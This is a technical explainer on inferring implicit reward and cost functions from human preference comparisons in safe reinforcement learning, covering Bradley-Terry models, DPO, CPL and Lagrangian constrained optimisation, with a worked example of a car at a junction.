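# Recovering Implicit Rewards and Costs from Preference Data in Safe Reinforcement Learning

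## Rewards, costs and comparisons of trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, with a number called the reward measuring its success. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or risk, and limits how much of it may accumulate. In the standard setup, an engineer writes both as functions before training starts. This is often hard in practice, especially for the cost, so researchers instead infer the functions from the judgements of people who watch two stretches of behaviour and say which is better or which is safer. Some methods train the program's behaviour directly on these judgements, without building a reward or cost function. Anyone who wants the two numbers must then recover them from the probabilities that the trained program gives to its actions.

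### The constrained problem

At each step, the program is in a state s and takes an action a, and the world then moves to a new state with some probability. For a self-driving car, the state might include its speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, and the action might be a turn of the wheel. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. A segment is part of a trajectory, usually short enough for a person to watch and judge. The reward r(s, a) measures how well a single step serves the task, and the cost c(s, a) measures how harmful or dangerous the step is.

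A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, the functions r and c, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and a budget b. The task is to find the policy that solves

maximise over π: E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b,

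where E_π stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces. A language model fits the same frame if one takes the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so that the trajectory has only one step. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the general definition, with several costs and a budget for each, and then work with a single cost, the harmfulness of a response.

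The budget limits only the average cost across trajectories. Suppose that c is 1 for each second a car spends above the speed limit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A policy that speeds for 100 seconds on one drive in ten, and never on the other nine, meets a budget of 10 because it averages ten seconds of speeding per drive. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of offsetting "safety compensation" and treats it as a pitfall of constraints on expected cost. Dai and colleagues start from a stricter constraint that every response to every prompt must satisfy, but use the average instead because reinforcement learning methods cannot easily guarantee the stricter one.

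### Why compare

This assumes that both r and c can be specified. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use self-driving as an example of a task where the reward is easy to specify but the cost is not. Travel time can serve as the reward. The cost function, however, has to penalise aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and anything else a passenger would reasonably object to, while accounting for nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Even a good cost function may take a lot of computation to evaluate in a detailed simulator, and people do not fully agree on what is safe. Chirra and colleagues still assume that the budget is known. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, also drop that assumption and treat the cost function and the budget as one unknown constraint.

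Suppose two drives reach the same destination, but one is well above the speed limit. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) point out in *PREFINE* that a person can say which drive was safer far more naturally than they can rate either one at, say, 7.3 out of 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also reports that in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. In its experiments, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. They answered an average query in three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

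That finding is about how well a program does a task, not how safely it does it. For safety, the argument relies more on examples like the two drives, although Chirra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave less consistent feedback as numbers than as yes-or-no answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison yields one bit, A over B, and a reward function is a whole table of numbers. Something has to connect the two. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden score u and assumes that

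P(A preferred to B) = exp u(A) / (exp u(A) + exp u(B)) = σ(u(A) − u(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. With equal scores the choice is a coin toss. As the gap widens, the probability of choosing the higher-scored item climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues compare the score to an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

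Nobody observes the scores, and the person judging may never have thought in numbers. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The model allows people to sometimes pick the lower-scored item, but the probability of this error approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues did not expect their contractors to be that reliable, so they also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however large the difference.

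When the hidden score stands for reward, u(A) is usually the sum of the rewards along segment A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this return-based account of preferences as the dominant one. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) illustrate a problem with it, using a task that gives reward only at a goal. If two segments both stop short of the goal, one heading towards it and the other away, both sums are zero. The return-based account therefore predicts that either segment is equally likely to be preferred, though a person would surely prefer the first. The regret-based account instead scores a segment by how little it falls short of optimal behaviour. Formally, the score is the sum of the optimal advantages of the segment's actions. An action's optimal advantage is how much better it is than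 the optimal policy's average in that state, counting all later consequences.

For cost the sign turns over, because people prefer less of it. If C(A) is the total cost of trajectory A, Li and colleagues write

P(A judged safer than B) = σ(C(B) − C(A)).

Dai and colleagues use the same model with a different convention. In their safety data, the "winner" of a pair is the more harmful response, so their cost formula has the same form as the reward formula. The two papers therefore order their pairs differently, which matters when comparing their formulas.

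### From comparisons to a policy

The older, explicit approach has two stages, and its standard example is Safe RLHF (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of tuning language models on people's preferences). The first stage fits a reward model and a cost model, two separate networks that each output a number, to the judgements under the Bradley-Terry model. The second stage runs constrained reinforcement learning, using the two models as if they were hand-written reward and cost functions. To enforce the budget, Dai and colleagues train the policy to maximise r − λc, where the multiplier λ rises while the expected cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, object that the errors of the two models accumulate in long control tasks and that the second stage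 adds optimisation problems.

Implicit methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones, with both measured against a fixed reference policy π_ref. The log-ratio of the trained policy to π_ref, multiplied by a temperature β, then serves as the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty for straying from π_ref. Hejna and colleagues extended the approach to multi-step tasks using the regret-based account, and Gong and colleagues and Verma and colleagues have since applied it to safety in simulated control. No network in these methods outputs a reward or a cost. Whatever the policy has learned about either is in its probabilities, and recovering it requires assumptions about how people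 judge and which behaviour the data cover.

### What people are asked

The question a person answers strongly affects what one can infer from the answer. In a reward comparison, the person says which of two segments does the task better, ignoring safety. In a safety comparison, the person says which is safer, ignoring task performance. Dai and colleagues collect both kinds of comparison on the same pairs of responses. If the request is for help with a crime, a full and well-organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Crowdworkers who rank the two qualities separately do not have to decide how to trade one off against the other.

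An overall comparison leaves that decision to the person, who says which segment they prefer, all things considered. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study data of this sort from crowds whose members want different things but avoid the same dangers. They regard such data, in which each answer mixes task goals and safety in unrecorded proportions, as the realistic case. The data of Verma and colleagues fall in between. Their preferred and dispreferred trajectories all have high reward, but the dispreferred ones also have high cost while the preferred ones have low cost, so a preference between them is more or less a safety comparison.

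The remaining kind of feedback is the safety label, a yes-or-no judgement on a single segment or response. Dai and colleagues' annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Chirra and colleagues ask for a segment to be labelled "unsafe" if the car or robot enters an unsafe state at any point in it. They chose this rule because looser ones can lead to inconsistent answers. However, a single label covers many steps and does not identify which one was unsafe. Shorter segments make the unsafe step easier to locate but require more labels.

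Safety labels show whether a trajectory is acceptable, which safety comparisons do not. A person can rank two reckless drives without indicating that both are unacceptable. Li and colleagues make this difference precise by treating a label as a comparison between the real trajectory and an imaginary one whose cost exactly equals the budget. A "safe" label then means that the real trajectory is preferred. Gong and colleagues use labels for safety and comparisons only for reward, explaining that safety comparisons are scarce and expensive to collect.

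### One junction, three manoeuvres

The later calculations use the example of a car waiting to turn across traffic at a junction, which it can do in one of three ways. The reward represents time saved, and the cost represents danger to others.

| Manoeuvre | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |

Going from slow to medium adds one unit of reward and one of cost. Going from medium to fast adds one more unit of reward but two of cost. The reference policy chooses each manoeuvre with probability 1/3, and β = 1, so log-ratios and rewards are in the same units. Because there is only one state and one step, a manoeuvre's return equals its reward, and its optimal advantage differs from its reward by the same constant for all three manoeuvres. The predicted choices are therefore the same under the return-based and regret-based accounts.

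Suppose people compare the manoeuvres on reward alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer fast to medium with probability σ(2 − 1) = σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and fast to slow with probability σ(2 − 0) = σ(2) ≈ 0.881. The corresponding odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, since each additional unit of reward difference multiplies the odds by e.

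## From preferences to an implicit reward

An implicit method has to encode the one-unit reward gap between the fast and medium manoeuvres in the policy's probabilities. The simplest case is a single decision with no later steps, the setting in which Rafailov and colleagues derived Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

### One decision

Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. A policy that simply maximised it would turn fast every time. Methods for tuning language models add a penalty for straying from the reference policy, so that in state s they

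maximise over π:  Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a) − β Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the behaviour it was fitted on, and the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

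This problem has an exact solution. Take the reference policy, multiply each action's probability by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z(s),  where Z(s) = Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( r(s, a)/β ).

To see that nothing does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s).

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into β log Z(s) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the only solution, and its objective value is β log Z(s).

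At the junction, the rewards for turning fast, medium and slow are 2, 1 and 0, the reference probabilities are all 1/3, and β = 1. The three weights are therefore proportional to e², e and 1, and the policy that maximises the penalised objective is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Its average reward is 1.575 and its penalty is 0.266, so the objective is 1.309, which equals log Z. Always turning fast would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.099, for an objective of 0.901. The reference policy has an average reward of 1 and no penalty, so its objective is 1.

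### Reading the reward back

The log-ratios of this policy are 0.691 for fast, −0.309 for medium and −1.309 for slow. Consecutive log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. Each is 1.309 below the true reward because the log-ratio leaves out β log Z(s). Recovering the reward gaps also requires knowing the temperature β. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy would be (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and its consecutive log-ratios would differ by 2, which must be multiplied by β to give the true gap of 1.

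For a language model, computing Z(s) would mean summing over every possible response to a prompt, and even an estimate is expensive. Comparisons make the sum unnecessary. Both actions in a pair start from the same state, so the same β log Z(s) appears in both rewards and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one from the other:

P(a preferred to a′ in s) = σ( β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) − β log( π*(a′|s)/π_ref(a′|s) ) ).

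For fast against medium this is σ(0.691 + 0.309) = σ(1) ≈ 0.731, the figure that the rewards themselves give.

Now drop the assumption that anyone knows the reward. Only the choices are on record. DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Writing a⁺ for the chosen action and a⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(a⁺|s)/π_ref(a⁺|s) ) − β log( π_θ(a⁻|s)/π_ref(a⁻|s) ) ) ].

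An explicit reward model is trained on the same loss, with a network's output in place of DPO's β × log-ratio. The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty enters implicitly through π_ref. Minimising this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then maximising it, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds, π_ref gives every action nonzero probability, and the data are unlimited and cover all the actions.

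During training, the loss gradient from each recorded pair pushes the log-probability of a⁺ up and that of a⁻ down, weighted by β times the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards assign to the opposite choice. A pair that the implicit rewards already order correctly by a wide margin has little effect. At the junction, once the log-ratios of fast and medium are one unit apart, the 73.1% of answers in favour of fast each have a weight of 0.269, and the 26.9% in favour of medium each have a weight of 0.731. Their effects cancel, so training stops changing the gap. If everyone had chosen fast, there would be no opposing effect, and the gap would grow for as long as training continued. The size of the implicit reward gap thus depends on how often people disagree with the majority. Rafailov and colleagues also tried an objective without this weighting and found that it could make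 the language model degenerate.

The reference policy π_ref matters as much as the trained one because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Ideally, π_ref is the model that produced the responses people compared. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to imitate the preferred responses and use it as π_ref.

### Many steps

A car makes a series of decisions, and an early one can matter mostly for what it makes possible later. With several steps, the regularised objective becomes

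maximise over π:  E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ].

Let V*(s) be the largest value of this objective that any policy can achieve starting from s. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in s and behaving optimally afterwards, leaving out the penalty on a itself:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the average is over the states that might follow.

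Once Q* is known, each state presents a single decision of the kind already solved, with Q* in the place of r. The solution has the same form, π* ∝ π_ref exp(Q*/β), and the best achievable value, which was β log Z(s) before, is now V*(s). Taking logarithms gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a),

where A* is the optimal advantage. Written out in terms of the reward, it is

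A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ] − V*(s).

So in a task with many steps, β × log-ratio equals the advantage of an action and not its reward. (V* counts the penalty as well as the reward, so "better than the optimal policy's average" here means better than the average after the penalty.)

This difference can make the implicit score rank two actions in the opposite order from their rewards. Suppose the car first picks a route. The back street earns a reward of 1 and the drive ends there. The main road earns nothing but leads to the junction, where the car chooses a manoeuvre as before. The reference policy takes each route half the time, and γ = 1. The junction is worth 1.309, as found above, so Q* is 1.309 for the main road and 1 for the back street. The optimal policy takes the main road with probability 0.577, which gives implicit scores of 0.143 for the main road and −0.166 for the back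 street. Reading these scores as rewards would wrongly suggest that taking the main road earns more immediate reward than taking the back street.

Confusing the reward with the optimal advantage is harmless for training a policy. Hejna and colleagues prove that both have the same optimal policy, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can use the log-ratios as rewards and produce the same behaviour. The advantage is a form of potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing which policy is best. The distinction matters when measuring how much a particular step contributed.

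The literature does not always distinguish rewards from advantages. Verma and colleagues apply the single-decision version of DPO to simulated robots, one state at a time. They pair an action from a recorded trajectory with an alternative sampled from the current policy, and call β × log-ratio an implicit reward. But their labels come from the cost of whole trajectories, so they reflect later consequences, and the score is closer to an advantage. The term "reward" would fit if each pair were judged on that step alone.

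### Preferences over regret

What the log-ratios of a whole segment add up to depends on what people had in mind when they compared it with another. The two accounts introduced earlier give the hidden score of a segment as

return-based:  u = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

regret-based:  u = Σₜ γᵗ A*(sₜ, aₜ) = −Σₜ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The bracketed term in the last expression is the regret of a step, the value lost by taking that action. Human tests give some reason to think that people judge by regret. If they do, the hidden score is already a sum of advantages, which is also a sum of log-probabilities. Hejna and colleagues built Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) on this equivalence.

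Their basic version has no reference policy. Its objective rewards randomness for its own sake, by charging β log π(a|s) at each step instead of β × log-ratio. The same derivation then gives A*(s, a) = β log π*(a|s), and substituting this into the regret-based Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

L_CPL = −E[ log σ( β Σ₊ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − β Σ₋ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ],

where Σ₊ runs over the steps of the preferred segment and Σ₋ over those of the other. At the junction, log π* is −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, and the gaps are 1 and 1 again. Leaving out a uniform reference policy shifts every step by the same constant, which cancels as long as the two segments have the same length.

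Hejna and colleagues also give a version with log-ratios, which they describe as a multi-step generalisation of DPO. It reduces to DPO when the segments are one step long and start in the same state. Gong and colleagues use this version for the reward part of their safe-control method.

One could instead train a network to output the advantage and extract a policy from it afterwards, but the output might not be a valid optimal advantage. Without a reference policy, exp(A*/β) must sum to 1 over the actions in every state, which is hard to enforce on a large network when the actions are continuous, as in controlling a robot's joints. A policy meets this condition automatically because its probabilities sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues show that CPL's policy is therefore always optimal for some reward function, however little data it was trained on. One such reward is β log π_θ. With this reward,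 the regularised objective is minus a KL divergence at every step, and π_θ is optimal because it makes each divergence zero.

That guarantee only concerns "some reward function", which may not be the one people had in mind. Hejna and colleagues prove separately that, given unlimited comparisons of all possible segments from people who judge by regret with Bradley-Terry noise, CPL recovers the optimal policy for those people's reward. The theorem also assumes a known discount factor γ, which real people cannot report. The paper lists this as a limitation, and its CPL experiments set γ to 1.

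A robot's dataset leaves out most possible actions, and many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that put most of their probability on actions missing from the data. Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying the sum for the dispreferred segment by a factor between 0 and 1, usually 0.5. Among policies with equal loss under the original formula, the altered loss is lower for those that make the recorded behaviour more probable. But the altered loss is no longer the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so the equation between log-probabilities and advantages holds exactly only without the factor.

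### When the two accounts agree

Return and regret turn out to differ by very little when the world is deterministic, meaning that each action leads to one certain next state. Take γ = 1 and add up the advantages along a segment that starts in s₀ and ends in s_k. The average over next states disappears, leaving

Σₜ A*(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ) ] = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(s_k) − V*(s₀).

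Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends survive. The sum of the advantages is the sum of the rewards, plus the value of where the segment ends, minus the value of where it began. (With discounting, each reward is multiplied by γᵗ and the end value by γᵏ.)

This holds in the two-step drive. Taking the main road and then turning fast has a return of 2 and log-ratios of 0.143 and 0.691, which sum to 0.834. The start has a value of 1.166 and the end has a value of 0, so the return plus the change in value is also 2 + 0 − 1.166 = 0.834. The back street has a return of 1, so its log-ratios sum to 1 − 1.166 = −0.166. The two drives differ by 1 in both return and summed log-ratios, even though the individual log-ratios do not resemble the individual rewards.

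The two accounts therefore predict the same choices whenever both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the start values cancel and the end values are zero. They also agree when the segments share both a start state and an end state, because the start values and the end values both cancel.

Language models meet these conditions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) revisits DPO, treating each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and choosing a token appends it, so the next state is certain. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt and end with an end-of-text token. The rewards along a response therefore add up to V*(s₀) plus the summed β × log-ratios, and V*(s₀) cancels in the comparison just as β log Z(s) did. Since the log-probability of a response is the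 sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the loss is the same as before.

The interpretation of a single token changes, because its β × log-ratio is an advantage rather than a reward. A token can therefore have a high score without earning any reward, because it makes a good continuation more likely. The 2024 paper also includes β log π_ref in its definition of Q*, so that a language model's raw output scores can be treated as Q-values. The Q* used here omits that term, but the advantage is the same in both conventions.

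In robot control, these conditions usually don't hold. For example, Hejna and colleagues sample 64-step segments from anywhere in a set of recorded runs, so two segments rarely start in the same state and often end before the task is done.

Suppose a person sees only the first step of each drive, where the car enters either the main road or the back street. If the person judges by return alone, the main road scores 0 and the back street 1, so the person should choose the main road with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.269. If the person judges by regret, the main road's advantage is higher by 0.309, and the probability rises to 0.577. The difference comes from the value of the end state, which also favours the segment heading for the goal in the earlier example.

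The starting position also affects the regret-based prediction. Suppose one car turns at medium speed at the junction and another takes the back street. Both earn 1 and both finish, so the return-based account gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret-based account gives the back street a probability of 0.536, because the first car started in a better position and so has more regret for the same return.

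The identity is also less reliable with trained networks than in theory. To create artificial regret-based labels for their experiments, Hejna and colleagues could have estimated the advantage from Q* − V*, from β log π*, from simulated continuations, or from the sum of rewards and end values. These are equal in theory, but with learned value functions and policies, they favored different segments often enough for the choice of method to matter. Hejna and colleagues chose the sum because it usually agreed best with the other estimates.

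### Random transitions

Everything in the last few paragraphs relied on certain next states. When chance decides what follows an action, the advantage contains the average value of the possible next states, while the recorded trajectory contains only the one that occurred. With γ = 1, the sum becomes

Σₜ A*(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(s_k) − V*(s₀) + Σₜ ( E[ V*(s′) | sₜ, aₜ ] − V*(sₜ₊₁) ).

Each term in the last sum measures how much worse the actual next state was, by chance, than the average one. These terms average out to zero over many drives, but they need not cancel when comparing two particular drives.

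Suppose the main road turns out to be blocked half the time, and a blocked drive ends with no reward. Consider two drives that took the main road. In one, the road was blocked. In the other, it was clear and the car turned slowly. Both drives started in the same place, finished and had a return of 0, so the return-based account predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. In the regret-based account, the advantages sum to −0.188 for the blocked drive and −1.497 for the slow one, so people are predicted to prefer the blocked drive with probability 0.787. Regret includes the loss from a poor choice at the junction but not the loss from the road being blocked.

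Whether people allow for luck in this way is an empirical question. If they do not, a method that equates summed log-ratios with the hidden score has a problem that more data cannot fix. Suppose people judge the same drives by return. The blocked drive and the slow one are equally good, so the log-ratio of turning slowly must be 0. The drives that end in a medium or fast turn earn 1 and 2, so those log-ratios must be 1 and 2. But a policy with these log-ratios would need probabilities of 1/3, e/3 and e²/3, which add up to about 3.7. No policy can therefore fit all the choices, and training can only find a compromise that gets some of them wrong.

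The same caution applies to language models in multi-turn conversations. The user's replies between the model's turns are random transitions in the model's environment, so the equality between summed log-ratios and summed rewards no longer follows.

### Keeping the reward by way of a Q-function

The value terms stand between the advantage and the reward, so a method that learns the values can subtract them. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, do this while keeping the return-based account. Rearranging the definition of Q gives the reward as

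r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ],

and for any fixed policy there is exactly one reward function for each Q-function. The method trains a network for Q, computes the right-hand side at each step, adds the results along a segment and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry model. In the two-step drive, the recovered reward for the main road is 1.309 − 1.309 = 0, as it should be. Because the formula has the average over next states in it, it remains correct in principle when transitions are random.

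V should be the value of the optimal policy, which is not yet known, so Hejna and Sadigh alternate between two updates. They adjust Q to fit the comparisons with V held fixed, then use a standard reinforcement learning step to move V towards the value of a better policy. At the end, they extract the policy from Q − V using the same exponential formula as before. Their method therefore needs no reward network, but unlike DPO and CPL, it still involves reinforcement learning. For a single decision, it gives the same result as DPO.

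A second difficulty is that adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change the Bradley-Terry model's predictions about segments of equal length. With γ = 0.99 and no end to the episode, adding 1 to each reward raises every Q-value by 100. Since the reinforcement learning step favours higher values, Q can drift upwards indefinitely. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalising the square of the implicit reward, which keeps the reward close to zero and selects one reward function from the many that fit. On benchmarks with real human comparisons, removing the penalty cut the score of a simulated hopping robot from 73.6 to 10.4 and that of a walking robot from 59.9 to 4.9.

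With the penalty, the method did about as well as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. On six of eight tasks, it scored within 5% of the explicit model or higher, though it scored higher on only two. Its results also varied less between training runs. However, Hejna and Sadigh report that the implicit reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, which sometimes made training less stable than it would have been with a fixed reward.

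## Adding an implicit cost and a budget

At the junction, the policy that maximises the regularised reward turns fast about two-thirds of the time. Its expected cost is 2.24, compared with 1.33 for the reference policy, so training on reward alone has made the car more dangerous. A budget on expected cost rules out such policies. For a single decision, the constrained problem has a solution of nearly the same form as before.

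### The constrained optimum

With a budget b, the problem becomes

maximise over π:  E_π[ r(s, a) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)  subject to  E_π[ c(s, a) ] ≤ b,

where the averages run over starting states as well as actions. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E_π[ r ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ( E_π[ c ] − b ).

A policy loses λ for every unit of expected cost above the budget and gains λ for every unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, and the rest is the regularised objective of the previous section with r − λc in the place of r. The solution therefore carries over:

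π_λ(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s, a) − λc(s, a))/β ) / Z_λ(s).

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) give the full proof in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. At the junction with λ = 1, the combined score r − λc is −1 for fast and 0 for both medium and slow. The weights are proportional to e⁻¹, 1 and 1, so the policy is (0.155, 0.422, 0.422). Expected cost falls from 2.24 to 0.888, and expected reward from 1.575 to 0.733.

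No policy that stays within a budget of 0.888 has a higher regularised objective than π₁. The last term of the Lagrangian would not penalise such a policy, so its L would exceed that of π₁, which is impossible because π₁ maximises L. So λ = 1 is the right value for a budget of 0.888. In practice the budget is set first, and someone has to find the λ that matches it.

A matching λ exists if at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below b, a requirement called strict feasibility or Slater's condition. (Liu and colleagues print it with a positive ε but must mean −ε, since the printed version would admit policies over the budget.) At the junction, always turning slowly satisfies the condition for any positive budget. With a budget of 0, always turning slowly is the only policy allowed, and no policy has a lower expected cost. Every π_λ with a finite λ gives the fast turn some probability,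 so its expected cost approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, and no finite λ meets the budget. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, consider the condition reasonable for language models, because a model that refuses harmful requests is safe even if it is less helpful.

A strictly feasible policy also puts a ceiling on λ. Write f(π) for the regularised objective, π* for the constrained optimum, λ* for its multiplier and π̄ for any policy strictly under budget. Since L(π̄, λ*) cannot exceed f(π*),

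λ* ≤ ( f(π*) − f(π̄) ) / ( b − E_π̄[ c ] ).

For the budget of 0.888, f(π*) is 0.652. Always turning slowly has an objective of −1.099 and no cost, so the ceiling is (0.652 + 1.099)/0.888 ≈ 1.97, while the true value is 1. Du and colleagues need such a ceiling for their algorithm, but f(π*) is unknown before training, so they tune the ceiling by trial and error.

### Finding the multiplier

Dai and colleagues adjust λ while they train the policy. Each adjustment depends on the current policy's expected cost, which they must estimate from fresh responses. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can find λ before training the policy.

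Their argument uses the fact that the regularised objective has a best value of β log Z. With r − λc as the reward and λb added back, the largest value of the Lagrangian is

D(λ) = β E_s[ log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s, a) − λc(s, a))/β ) ] + λb.

This is the dual function. For a policy within the budget, the last term of the Lagrangian is zero or positive, so D(λ) is at least as large as that policy's objective, whatever the value of λ. Under strict feasibility, the smallest value of D over λ ≥ 0 equals the best objective within the budget, and the λ at which D is smallest is the right multiplier. For the junction with b = 0.888:

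| λ | Policy (fast, medium, slow) | Expected cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 2.240 | 1.309 |
| 0.5 | (0.384, 0.384, 0.233) | 1.535 | 0.804 |
| 1 | (0.155, 0.422, 0.422) | 0.888 | 0.652 |
| 2 | (0.013, 0.265, 0.721) | 0.305 | 1.005 |

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the derivatives for a single cost:

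D′(λ) = b − E_πλ[ c ],  D″(λ) = (1/β) E_s[ Var_πλ( c ) ].

The slope of D is the budget minus the expected cost. Its second derivative is a variance, which is never negative, so D is convex and the expected cost never rises as λ rises. Binary search can therefore find the optimal λ. The expected cost is 1.535 at λ = 0.5, which is over budget, and 0.305 at λ = 2, which is under budget, so the optimal λ lies between them. If the expected cost is within the budget even at λ = 0, as it would be for b = 2.5, λ stays at 0 and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the optimal policy has an expected cost equal to the budget.

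This problem has only one unknown per constraint, however large the language model is. Because its sums run over π_ref alone, one can sample responses from the reference policy once, score them, and reweight the same sample for each candidate λ, without training a new policy until the search is over. At the junction, a fast turn in the sample would have 7.39 times the weight of a slow one at λ = 0 and 0.37 times the weight at λ = 1.

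Huang and colleagues draw 128 responses for each of 1,000 prompts and report that λ is overestimated with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, particularly under strict safety requirements. This is probably because a small sample has too few of the safe responses that the reweighting should favour, so the expected cost looks harder to reduce than it is. Adding prompts does not fix this, because the logarithm in D applies to each prompt's sample separately.

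The constrained optimum is unique because the KL penalty rules out ties, but the multipliers may not be when there are several costs. Suppose a second cost is always twice the first and has twice the budget. Then only λ₁ + 2λ₂ affects the policy, so many pairs of multipliers are equally valid. Huang and colleagues prove that, under strict feasibility, the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the costs depends on the prompt alone. With a single cost, this condition fails only if the policy cannot affect the cost. In that case, strict feasibility means that every policy is under budget, so λ is 0.

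### One policy for reward, one for cost

So far r and c have been known functions. Now suppose that only comparisons are available, some about reward and some about safety. DPO on the reward comparisons gives a policy π_r whose log-ratios contain the reward. DPO on the safety comparisons, with the safer action as the preferred one, gives a second policy

π_c(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( −c(s, a)/β ) / Z_c(s).

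At the junction, π_c is (0.035, 0.259, 0.705). Reversing the sign of its log-ratios gives the implicit cost,

−β log( π_c(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = c(s, a) + β log Z_c(s),

which is 2.250 for fast, 0.250 for medium and −0.750 for slow. The gaps of 2 and 1 are correct, and every value is 0.750 below the true cost.

Substituting the two log-ratios into the constrained optimum gives

π_λ(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · ( π_r(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) · ( π_c(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) )^λ.

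The unknown terms log Z_r and log Z_c depend only on the state, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Multiplying the three policies at the junction with λ = 1 gives (0.155, 0.422, 0.422) again. *PoEM* (2026) states the same rule for any weighted sum of rewards. It adds that when training falls short of the optimum, the product is still the exact optimum for the scores implicit in the trained policies, but those scores may differ from the ones behind people's choices.

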